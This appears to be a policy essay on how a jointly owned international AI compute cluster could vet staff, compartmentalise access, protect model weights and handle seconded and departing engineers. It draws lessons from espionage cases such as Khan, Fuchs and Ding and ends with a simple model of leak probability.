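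Belfield adds that investigators may ask about sexual preferences, and that cleared staff may need permission to attend a conference abroad. The investigators want to know whether someone is trustworthy and whether a foreign service could bribe, blackmail or frighten them. Many government sites admit only citizens, or even only people born in the country, and turn away anyone with close friends or family in a hostile state.

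Gekker and colleagues argue that company checks are too weak for people who handle model weights or unpublished methods. One of their examples is the North Koreans who have obtained remote IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. A thorough investigation would probably expose their false identities. The other example is Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, whom such an investigation would probably have missed.

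The paper draws on interviews and a workshop with more than twenty people from industry, government and research, who scored possible security measures. Government background checks ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. The experts apparently thought the checks were worth the money but not decisive.

The security levels for AI companies that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024 give a sense of how much else a cluster would need. They run from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and insiders, while SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop determined states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached SL3. Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could get there in about a year and reach SL4 in two to three years. SL5 would take at least five years and the active help of national security agencies,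 which can run secure sites and detect a foreign service's attempts to place or recruit staff.

The US government has begun to offer that help. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The partnerships are meant to include help with vetting staff. The scheme is voluntary and applies to companies, so it would not decide who vets a foreign partner's engineers.

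Government help would also get round a legal obstacle. California requires an employer who commissions an investigative report on a candidate to disclose the nature of the inquiry, get written consent and let the candidate ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, since employers don't want to show a suspected agent the assessment. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation.

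The same article proposes matching the depth of the check to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists. People who work with unreleased models, or test them for weapons knowledge, would answer questions about their foreign ties. The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would need something close to a full clearance, with continuous checks afterwards. This seems sensible for a shared cluster too, because only a small group would face the most intrusive questions. But the owners would first have to agree which jobs belong in that group.

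### Accepting another country's clearance

Under Urenco's arrangement, each state vets its own citizens and the others accept the result. This is practical because a person's own country usually holds their police, tax and employment records, and its investigators speak the language and have legal powers there. It also means that no government has to let a foreign service question its citizens. The EU's institutions and NATO likewise rely on clearances issued by member states, and American arms-export rules allow some transfers of technical data to foreign staff who hold a clearance from their host government.

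The best-known failure of this arrangement is the case of Klaus Fuchs, who gave Soviet intelligence a description of the first American bomb. Fuchs, a German communist, fled to Britain in 1933. He joined the British bomb project in 1941, began passing its secrets to the Soviets that year and became a British subject in 1942. In late 1943 Britain sent him to the United States with its mission to the Manhattan Project, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted him.

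MI5, the British security service, had a report from the 1930s that Klaus Fuchs was a communist. The report was easy to discount because it came from a consulate of Nazi Germany, and the atomic bomb project badly needed physicists. MI5 chose not to mention it to the Americans, who knew that Britain had cleared Fuchs but not that there had been doubts about him.

American investigators might not have done better. They objected to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, because of his communist connections, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered his clearance in 1943 because he thought Oppenheimer indispensable. Groves might have kept Fuchs for the same reason. American vetting also let through American spies. Belfield names several who helped the Soviet Union, including the Greenglasses. David Greenglass was an army machinist at Los Alamos.

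Still, if the Americans had known about the old report, they could have watched Fuchs or given him a narrower job. A shared cluster that relied on national clearances would do better if partners shared their doubts about people as well as their clearance decisions, at least for the most sensitive posts. Security services would resist this, because a file can reveal their sources. Just Security's idea of giving companies only a recommendation would also leave an employee's colleagues not knowing what to look out for.

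National clearances are weakest where a state has a reason to be lenient. A country that pays for a tenth of a cluster will want its engineers inside, and it bears only part of the loss if one of them steals. Its partners would see that an engineer had been cleared but couldn't tell how thorough the check had been. It is also unclear who would vet someone from outside the partnership, such as Khan, who had spent most of his life outside the Urenco states.

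### Leaving it to the host

If the host country vetted everyone, as Belfield's plan implies, there would be one standard and one agency responsible for it. That agency could also investigate and search on the spot when something went wrong. If the host were the United States, its export law would also apply, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Treaty of Almelo had no such rule.

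The partners would have to accept the host's decisions, which can change suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. If it imposed similar controls on a shared cluster in the United States, British and Dutch engineers could lose access to a model that their governments had helped to pay for.

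Just Security, citing The Information, also reports that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. The companies objected, and an executive order issued that June did not include the ban.

The partners might find the vetting hard to accept. The host's investigators would collect details of the debts, drug use and private lives of other countries' best engineers, which is the information an intelligence service needs to recruit them. Close American allies might accept this. The bridge powers seem less likely to, since no member leads the group. Abecassis and colleagues want them to share a few core facilities among the participating countries. With several sites, each host would vet to its own standard, and staff who moved between sites would need the other hosts to accept the result.

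A host country also depends on other countries for a person's records from before they arrived, as the Dutch did with Khan. If the host is careless, nobody else checks. The Netherlands, where Khan worked, gave him his clearance, whatever its level.

### A joint body

A joint vetting office would solve some of these problems, but neither proposal includes one. The same people would ask every candidate the same questions, and no government would have the last word on its own citizens. The office could also decide on fourth-country nationals, as Urenco's Joint Committee was supposed to.

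But a joint office would have no police files or informants of its own. It would have to ask each national service for information, and the services would probably share less than they use themselves. A country that wanted to protect an employee could send very little. The office would also be a prime target for spies, because it would hold a complete list of the cluster's staff and their weaknesses, and someone would have to vet the office's own staff too.

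A joint vetting body would decide too late if it met as rarely as Urenco's Joint Committee. An AI company can make an offer within days, and a researcher with other offers is unlikely to wait for the next meeting. If one country could veto candidates, using that veto would invite retaliation. Majority voting would avoid the veto, but a government might then have to admit someone it considered a spy.

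A combination of the three looks more workable than any one alone. The home country would investigate, since it has the records, and would pass on any serious doubts. A small joint office would set the questions, review a sample of files from every country and decide the cases that no member can judge alone, such as fourth-country nationals and people who have lived mostly abroad. The host would control entry to the site and could suspend anyone at once, but would have to give the partners its reasons. The file review matters most, because it would give partners some evidence of how carefully each country had checked its own people, but security services would like it least.

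### What a clearance cannot tell the owners

Even a careful clearance tests only whether someone is likely to betray the state that grants it or give in to pressure. The owners would also want to know where the person may go next and what people there could do with the technology, because the risk that it will spread also depends on these. Of the items Gekker and colleagues list, foreign contacts and travel come closest to covering this, but they are included to show whether a foreign service might have leverage over the candidate.

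In a shared cluster, an engineer whom her own government trusts completely might be the person it asks to bring home a training method. Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores* (2026) reports comments by Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, after the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI. McGuire said AI was too powerful for countries other than the United States and China to ignore, and that stealing it was the fastest and cheapest way to catch up. If he is right, some of the cluster's owners would also have a motive to steal, and the clearances they give their own staff would not protect against that.

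Loyalties also change after the check, as Khan's did. The three Germans who helped Iraq had worked for MAN for years before doing so. Fuchs is the exception among these cases, since he was already spying when Britain vouched for him to the Americans. Because loyalties can change, Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changes significantly. Regular checks might pick up new debts, unexplained trips or a second job.

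Re-checking staff periodically would add a lot of work. Suppose a cluster has 2,000 cleared staff and a tenth leave each year, roughly the rate at the big AI companies. It would need 200 new investigations a year to replace them, and another 400 if it re-checked everyone every five years. A five-yearly review would probably have missed Khan, who left only about sixteen months after his first offer to Pakistan. Continuous monitoring would be quicker, but employees would have to accept having their bank accounts and travel watched for as long as they stayed.

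Some staff would refuse vetting. Belfield expects the strictest security levels to severely hurt recruitment, retention and the pace of research. Gekker and colleagues favour more vetting but warn that overly restrictive rules can slow research and put off the best people. They suggest a lighter option, in which the government checks a person only for links to foreign intelligence and issues no formal clearance. For most jobs at a cluster, that may be the most the owners could reasonably ask.

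### The dispute over nationality

A nationality rule is quicker to apply than any of this, since a passport takes a minute to check. It would also have excluded Khan, whatever his intentions.

Its supporters point to foreign governments' efforts to recruit AI staff. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors quote a message to Alfozan from his contact in the Saudi royal family, "Saudi needs you more than [sic] the US!" They say he agreed to go but wanted to wait until his shares vested. The messages show how a government can use personal ties that an American competitor would lack. They are not evidence of spying, because recruiting a compatriot is legal and Silicon Valley companies recruit one another's staff in much the same way.

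After the arrest, Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued that technology companies should concentrate on hiring Americans. Amy Kremer of the campaign group Humans First called foreign nationals at AI companies a national security threat in Mint's *AI national security threat*. She pointed out that a spy can learn something useful without stealing a model, such as what a company is working on and with whom, but that is equally true of an American spy.

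The first argument against excluding foreign nationals is that many leading AI researchers come from abroad. About 70 per cent of the leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a Georgetown University research centre cited by Just Security. In another count, 38 per cent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team estimated in April 2026 that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American. She asked for a faster route to citizenship for the others, whom she called a national strategic asset.

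These figures overstate how many people a citizenship rule would exclude, because many people born or educated abroad have since become Americans, and others come from allied countries that would be partners in a cluster. They are a better guide to the effect of a rule based on birthplace, like the one at some government sites. A birthplace rule would have kept Fuchs out of the wartime bomb project, but a citizenship rule would not, because he had become British by the time he went to America. The birthplace rule would also have excluded Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from the Nazis who showed the British government in 1940 that a bomb was feasible.

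Suspicion by nationality also harms people who have done nothing wrong. In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage that came to include cases against university researchers accused of hiding ties to China. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT, and the department ended the programme the next month, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias. The South China Morning Post reported during the same period that American universities had removed some Chinese-American professors for allegedly failing to disclose ties to China, and that some Chinese scholars had lost their visas without explanation. Some of the programme's cases ended in convictions, so the threat was real, but a researcher deciding where to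 work would have noticed what happened to Hu and Chen.

Excluding people can even send know-how to the countries it was meant to be kept from. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that excluding people by nationality sends talent elsewhere and speeds up China's efforts to do without the United States. He favours openness by default, with strict safeguards in a few clearly defined fields. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar argument about research grants. A scientist whom the government turns down over his affiliations keeps the idea and has a reason to look for money abroad, and a rare unscrupulous one might go to a hostile government. Neither gives a figure for how many people have done this. The risk is greatest with people who already know the secret, so it is a stronger argument against expelling staff than against refusing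 to hire applicants.

Frontier AI is close to the kind of field where Simon would allow strict safeguards, so his argument does not rule out a nationality rule for the most sensitive posts at a cluster. American arms-export rules offer a middle way. They accept some foreign clearances, and they also let an employer screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with officials there. Under this screening, nationality can lead to further checks but does not by itself disqualify someone. The rules are less flexible for Chinese nationals, because the United States has a policy of refusing arms-export licences for them.

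Urenco's rule was similar in principle, since it required the Joint Committee to decide and banned no one outright. For a cluster, that seems better than a ban, provided the committee meets often enough to answer before the candidate takes another job. An American company would find it hard to adopt even this rule by itself, because US law forbids discrimination against non-citizens unless the government requires it. The partner governments would therefore have to write the rule into their agreement.

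The partners would also have to decide who counts as an outsider. In Belfield's partnership, an American would be a citizen of the host country. In the project Abecassis and colleagues propose, an American would be a fourth-country national. So would a Canadian-born researcher who had moved to California and given up her Canadian passport, even though they hope to bring people like her home.

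## Dividing access, and rules for seconded and departing staff

Besides vetting staff, the owners of a shared cluster would need rules on what each person can access, what may leave the site, and what obligations people have to the partners once they stop working there. Most of these rules have some counterpart at Urenco or at an AI company, so there is some basis for predicting their effects.

### Access by task

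Under access by task, an engineer has access to the files, machines and meetings that her current task requires, and loses it when the task ends. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of strictness, each adding to the one below. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with the colleagues who need it, without much paperwork. At level 3, the organisation defines its compartments, gives them code names and keeps a list of who may enter each one. Those people sign a separate confidentiality agreement, and software enforces the lists. At level 4, encryption and the operating system keep the compartments apart, so that even an administrator in one cannot read files in another. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments.

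An engineer whose own government asks her to bring home a training method is an insider backed by a state. Only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop states, so level 3 is probably too weak for a cluster's most valuable work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the main defence against an agent planted by a state, because the agent would reach only one area.

Khan's case suggests adding a record of everything each person has worked on to these lists. Each of his assignments at FDO gave him a reasonable amount to read, but nobody considered them together. A cluster's security officer would need to see this record before approving a new task. It would also show when someone was collecting papers that reveal little until they are combined, like the drawings Schaab sold.

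AI research is hard to divide into compartments. An engineer investigating a failed training run may have to look at the data, the code and the chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on working across compartments particularly hard for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. A cluster would probably end up with a small group who can see nearly everything and a much larger group with more limited access.

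An AI agent that works for an engineer should be able to read only what she can, or she could use it to get round the access list. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permissions for AI agents third in importance among their security priorities.

### The same rules for contractors

Khan was never an employee of Urenco, and the treaty's detailed rules for visitors did not apply to him. In 1979 Tam Dalyell asked the government what authorisation a person needed to enter the Almelo plant, and from whom. Hansard records no direct answer. A shared cluster should have a simple rule that nobody gets a badge or an account until the cluster's own security office has approved them, whoever employs them.

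The contractors would include the chip makers' service engineers, the firms that run the cooling and power, and software companies whose staff log in remotely. Their contracts would have to let the cluster's staff inspect how they handle its information, and would have to bind their subcontractors too. At level 5, RAND also recommends that the owners buy through separate channels for different compartments, so that one compromised supplier could not reach them all.

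A small supplier may not be able to afford these measures, and a large chip maker may refuse to let foreign officials examine its staff. The cluster could avoid imposing the measures on many firms by giving them no sensitive information. A company that delivers pumps, for example, does not need to know what the building is for. Khan's use of Urenco's suppliers is a reason to keep even the list of suppliers confidential.

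### Weights that partners can use but not copy

The closest counterpart to Urenco's sealed centrifuges is a model that answers questions from all the partner countries while its weights stay inside the cluster. A partner's hospital or ministry could use the model without receiving a copy of the weights.

AI companies already do part of this. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights, which works because a weight file is enormous and the model's answers are small. Suppose the file is one terabyte and the limit is 100 kilobytes a second. That is enough for about 16,000 words of answers every second, but copying the whole file would take almost four months, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic's report presents these measures as protection against non-state attackers, and the company expects to find faults in them.

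A stricter version would lock the weights into the hardware. In 2024, RAND proposed that companies develop devices that decrypt the weights only inside a secure processor and never release them in readable form. SecurityWeek reported that such measures might take five years to implement. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among their top priorities.

Another design particularly suited to joint ownership is a processor with a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes such processors for countries that test each other's models. A shared cluster could require several partners to approve every program that touches the weights, so that no government could secretly add one that copies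 them out. But Scher and Thiergart warn that today's chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state, and a host government would have the chips on its own territory.

Current practice is some way behind these ideas. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading labs had just finished the second of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights and were moving to the third, with a few starting on the fourth. Companies do not publish their level, so this is hard to check.

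Even perfect hardware would not fully protect the model. Researchers have to change the weights to improve it, so they need more access than users do, just as ETC's engineers know things that the operators of a centrifuge plant do not. A partner could also train its own model on the shared model's answers, and the partners would have to settle in their agreement whether to allow this.

Partners would also depend on whoever controls the site. If the host cut them off, they would have paid for a model they could no longer use. They could at least ask for a promise of equal supply like the one ETC gave Urenco and Areva. A sealed module might eventually let each partner run the model at home, which would make them less dependent on the host.

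### Two signatures before anything leaves

Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a similar requirement for the most sensitive know-how from level 4. A shared cluster could apply this rule to any transfer of weights, code or internal documents off the site, and require the two approvers to come from different partner countries. Otherwise two officials from one country could approve any transfer their government wanted.

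FDO let Khan take classified reports home for his wife to translate, and everyone who had to agree worked for that one Dutch company. The rule might catch a lapse like this, because a British or German approver would at least have asked why the reports were going to a private house.

If a researcher needs two signatures for every slide she shows at a conference, though, the second signer will soon stop reading. The cluster could require both signatures only for higher-graded material, publish a list of what anyone may take, and have someone check a sample of past approvals. Approvers may also sign as a favour to a colleague. Someone scanned Ding's badge for him while he was in China, and he could perhaps have got a signature in the same way.

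### Tying approval of outsiders to access

The partners could require a joint decision on every fourth-country national, as the Urenco governments did. The mistake at FDO was that Khan's hiring did not depend on that decision. Software can now enforce the requirement by blocking access to restricted folders for anyone without a decision on file. Applicants who are still waiting could start on work that needs no approval, which might keep some of them from taking another job.

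The partners would have to decide whether a long-term resident counts as an outsider. Ding became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, according to NDTV Profit, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, did so in 2020. If the partners had treated permanent residents as their own people, a committee would never have reviewed either of them. A rule based on citizenship would have brought both before the committee, but the committee would have had no obvious reason to refuse them.

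### Reporting suspicions and departures

Urenco's partners learned about Khan only if the Dutch chose to tell them. A shared cluster could leave less to the host's choice by automatically sending its access records to every partner's security office. If an employee uploaded files to a private account, those offices would see it at the same time as the host.

People would still have to supply some information, such as a colleague's doubts or the result of an interview. The agreement could require a first report within a few days of reasonable suspicion, before anyone has finished investigating, and a second report on the outcome. This rule would have required the Dutch to report their limited inquiry into Khan in 1975.

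Notifying the partners of every departure would produce too many notices. If 500 people work at the cluster and a fifth leave each year, the partners would get a hundred notices a year, almost all about ordinary career moves. If notices were required only for the fifty people with the broadest access, the partners would get about ten a year and could discuss each one.

The experts in Gekker and colleagues' paper ranked sharing information about incidents second in importance. The paper attributes the lack of sharing mainly to missing institutions, since companies already know they face the same attackers. It suggests that reports leave out identifying details and include near misses. Anonymous reports would work well for a new method of attack, but partners need the name to judge whether a particular engineer is a risk. A false suspicion can ruin a career, so the cluster should restrict names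 to a few security officers in each country and require them to record when they have cleared someone.

Automatic records also have a drawback, because they would show every partner what the others' researchers are working on, and a spy in any one of the security offices could read them all.

### Protected channels for warnings

If they had been able to report outside their companies, Frits Veerman might have taken his suspicions at FDO to someone who could act, and some of MAN's staff might have done the same with what they knew about Stemmler and Busse.

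A shared cluster could have a small joint office that receives staff reports and answers to all the partners. The office would need a way to question anonymous informants, such as a messaging system. It would also need some power over dismissals, for instance a rule that an employer must get the office's consent to dismiss an employee within two years of that employee's report. FDO applied to dismiss Veerman a few months after he showed its managers Khan's letter.

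Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower protection at level 2, among the basics that most organisations could afford. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims countries make about their AI work, including how they develop their models. The same office could therefore receive warnings about both theft and dangerous models.

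The confidentiality agreements that protect compartments could keep staff from reporting problems to the office, because an engineer who has promised not to mention a project to anyone outside it cannot explain what is wrong there. Each agreement would need an exception for the office, and the office would need staff cleared for every compartment, which would increase the number of people who can see everything.

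A government might also break the rules. For example, a ministry might ask an engineer it has seconded for a training method, and she might want to report the request even though the ministry pays her salary.

### Who a seconded engineer works for

In a secondment, the home employer normally pays the salary, holds the person's job open, and can discipline or dismiss them. The host directs their daily work and decides what they may see. If something goes wrong, the host can usually do little more than send the person back.

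During Khan's sixteen days at Almelo, FDO employed him, UCN ran the site, and the secrets he was translating came from the German partner. Any of the three could have assumed that another was watching him.

The European Commission borrows officials from national governments on clearer terms. Their home administrations continue to employ and pay them, but these seconded national experts must act solely in the Commission's interest and may not take instructions from home. The rule still relies on the experts to follow it, and they may want to stay on good terms with their home ministry because they hope for promotion there.

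CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the best-known multinational laboratory, and most scientists who do experiments there remain employees of their home institutes. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, so it has little need to control what visiting physicists take home and is a poor model for protecting secrets.

A cluster would first need full control of access, so that it could shut out a seconded engineer at once without asking her employer. The employer would promise not to ask her for reports on anything outside an agreed list, and to investigate if the cluster produced evidence of a breach. She would sign a confidentiality contract directly with the cluster, and it would remain in force after the secondment. The cluster might also have to offer her a job if her employer punished her for reporting an improper request,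 since a foreign committee's promise to protect her would otherwise mean little.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include compulsory holidays and rotating duties from level 4, because irregularities tend to come to light when somebody else takes over a job. Fixed-term secondments have the same advantage, since someone else takes over when each one ends, but they also mean that more people see the secrets over the years.

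### What a seconded engineer may take home

No contract can stop a seconded employee from taking her skill home, but she can leave files, notebooks and copies of code behind. The hard cases fall between these two, such as her knowledge that a certain method failed.

A partner that pays for the cluster may insist on learning from it. Learning was a large part of why Urenco's founders cooperated, and they agreed to exchange even their plant costs. A country that receives only a model's answers is a customer, and if the project collapses, the country will have spent a great deal and be no better able to train a model. Small countries that join because they cannot stay at the frontier alone would find this especially hard to accept.

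If every partner holds all the know-how, it is only as safe as the most careless country keeps it. Urenco's partners shared freely, and Khan stole their secrets while working for one Dutch subcontractor.

The partners could hand methods over formally instead of relying on returning staff. They would agree which methods each partner may have, and two approvers would release a written account of each method to a named laboratory that follows the cluster's rules. The newest methods could be held back for six to twelve months, after which they would be much less useful to a rival, but a partner could still learn from them how to train a good model. Belfield sees access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining a project like this, so some countries might join even if they received less know-how.

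The returning engineer could then talk freely about anything in the released account. Nobody could check what she said about the rest in casual conversation, but she and her colleagues would at least know what she was allowed to share. FDO's staff had no such guidance when Khan's letters arrived from Pakistan.

### Leaving, and pay for waiting

When someone leaves, the cluster would close their accounts, collect their papers and ask where they are going. It would also review what they copied over at least the past year. Google reviewed Ding's copying only after it learned of his company. Colleagues should hear that the person no longer has access, so they recognise a friendly request from them for a detail as a problem.

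The owners could impose a cooling-off period on departing staff whose know-how is all in their memory. An unpaid ban would cost the owners least, but California voids such clauses, and German law makes them binding only if the employer pays at least half the old salary. A cluster with staff from many countries would face several such legal systems at once. An unpaid ban would also punish people who have done nothing wrong, and some would leave with a grievance, as Stemmler and Schaab did.

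Paying people to wait costs more but is still cheap for a project of this size. Suppose the fifty people with the broadest access earn $1 million a year each and ten of them leave every year. Twelve months of full pay for each would cost $10 million a year, while the clusters might cost hundreds of billions. Covering all 500 staff at the same salary and rate of departure would cost $100 million a year, which is harder to justify when most of them know little that a rival lacks.

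Even with pay, a cooling-off period takes a researcher out of a fast-changing field for a year, so the cluster could let people teach or work on other subjects during it. Some would still refuse the job because of the clause. Someone who moved to a country that ignores the clause would lose little more than the pay, which a rival could easily replace. The cooling-off period therefore works best on people who intend to comply.

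At level 5, the measures in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' paper extend to travel restrictions and on-site housing. These would keep know-how from leaving better than any payment, but few leading researchers seem likely to accept them.

### How likely a leak would be

A calculation helps show which of these measures matters most. Suppose each of n people with access has probability p of leaking something serious in any given year. The chance that nobody leaks in T years is (1 − p)^(nT), so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^(nT). The figures below use five years. The values of p are assumptions, because nobody knows the real rate.

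| People with access | Yearly chance per person | Chance of at least one leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1% | 92% |
| 500 | 0.05% | 71% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 22% |
| 50, counting former staff | 0.1% | about 30% |
| 50 | 1% | 92% |

Even if vetting halved everyone's likelihood of leaking, which would be a great success, a leak would still be more likely than not. Cutting the number of people with access from 500 to 50 would reduce the risk far more. But those 50 would be the most valuable targets for a foreign intelligence service, and if that made each of them ten times as likely to leak, the cut would not reduce the risk at all.

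People who have left can still leak, as the men from MAN did. With fifty posts and a yearly turnover of 20 per cent, ten people leave each year, and about a hundred have held a post after five years. If former staff are as likely to leak as current ones, the chance of a leak rises from 22 to about 30 per cent. The chance rises by less than the number of people because the fifty replacements were exposed for only part of the five years.

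The formula assumes that people leak independently, each with the same probability every year. The leaks at MAN were not independent, because Busse recommended Stemmler to the Iraqis and Stemmler brought in Schaab. For the same average rate, a leak is less likely to happen at all if people leak in groups, but worse when it does. An obvious cause of group leaks at a shared cluster would be one government giving the same order to all its seconded engineers.

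Compartmentalization mainly limits how much each leak gives away. If the 500 people work in ten separate groups of fifty, the chance of a leak somewhere is still 92 per cent, but the chance of a leak from any particular group is 22 per cent.

### The rules against the cases

The next table gives a judgement on whether each rule, if followed, would have prevented or limited the leak. People at FDO often did not follow the rules they had.

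| Rule | Khan | Men from MAN | Fuchs | Ding | Alfozan (alleged) | Lawful job change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access by task | Partly; his work touched most of the machine | Partly; Stemmler would have returned papers | Partly, with a narrower job | Partly; fewer files | Partly; fewer search results | Partly; less to remember |
| Weights usable but not copyable | No | No | No | No | No | No |
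| Two signatures for exports | Probably, for papers he took home | Partly; many papers were unregistered | No; he could write it down | Probably, if it covered every route out | No | No |
| Same rules for contractors | Probably | Hardly | No | No | No | No |
| Joint approval of outsiders | Yes | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Only for outsiders |
| Prompt reporting to partners | Partly; earlier export controls | Perhaps, before the Vienna sale | Perhaps, if it covered old doubts | Hardly | Hardly | Shows where know-how went |
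| Protected warnings | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Perhaps | Unclear | No |
| Paid cooling-off period | No | No | No | No | No | Delays it |

The row on weights is all noes because none of these people took weights or is accused of it. The rule is still worth keeping, since a stolen weight file is the one thing a thief could use at once. But a cluster that spent its whole security budget on protecting the file would be guarding against something that has not yet happened in any of these cases.

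Several rules would each have obstructed Khan, but hardly any would have stopped Fuchs, who was already a spy when he arrived and had clearance from a partner. The cooling-off period, by contrast, affects only people who break no law.

The Alfozan allegations are the hardest case for rules about files. Prosecutors say his phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company, and that he seems to have uploaded some recordings to a file-sharing service (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, requiring two signatures would not have prevented the photograph.

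Brass-Gershovich and colleagues bar outside devices from secure research areas at level 4 and add soundproofed rooms. Their experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that such physical measures were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against a state. The recorder at OpenAI gives some support to the second group, although a routine search was enough to find it, without any special construction.

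### What the rules would cost

Experts on both sides accepted that the danger was real and that strict security would slow the work down. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the delay for a particular organisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the constraints from level 3 upwards. At level 5 there are no exceptions, even when a system has failed and the person who could repair it lacks permission to enter.

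Nobody has reliably measured the delay. If the rules took up a tenth of the working time of 500 researchers, the cluster would lose the work of fifty people, as many as the inner group in the example above. Gekker and colleagues add that strict limits on staff can create single points of failure, where one absent colleague holds up everyone else.

Independent researchers would also hear less about how the cluster's models work, because at level 4 the employer reviews what staff publish and sets rules for their social media. Fewer people inside could see enough to notice a danger. Scher and Thiergart describe protected processors that might let outsiders test a model without being able to copy it, but they point out that the science of such tests is young and may be unable to confirm many of the properties that matter.

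Recruitment would be harder because researchers could do similar work at a company with fewer demands. Level 4 also requires staff to report personal relationships, work remotely only from approved places, and submit to checks when leaving the secure area. High pay would compensate some people, but others would care more about their privacy than the money.

The owners could keep these costs down by protecting some things at a higher level than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. A shared cluster could do the same for most of its staff and apply level 4 to know-how only for the fifty or so who see the whole.

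Every partner would want its own citizens among the fifty, though, partly for prestige and partly to learn. If ten partners each got five more places, the group would double to a hundred, and on the assumptions above the chance of a leak within five years would rise from 22 to 39 per cent.
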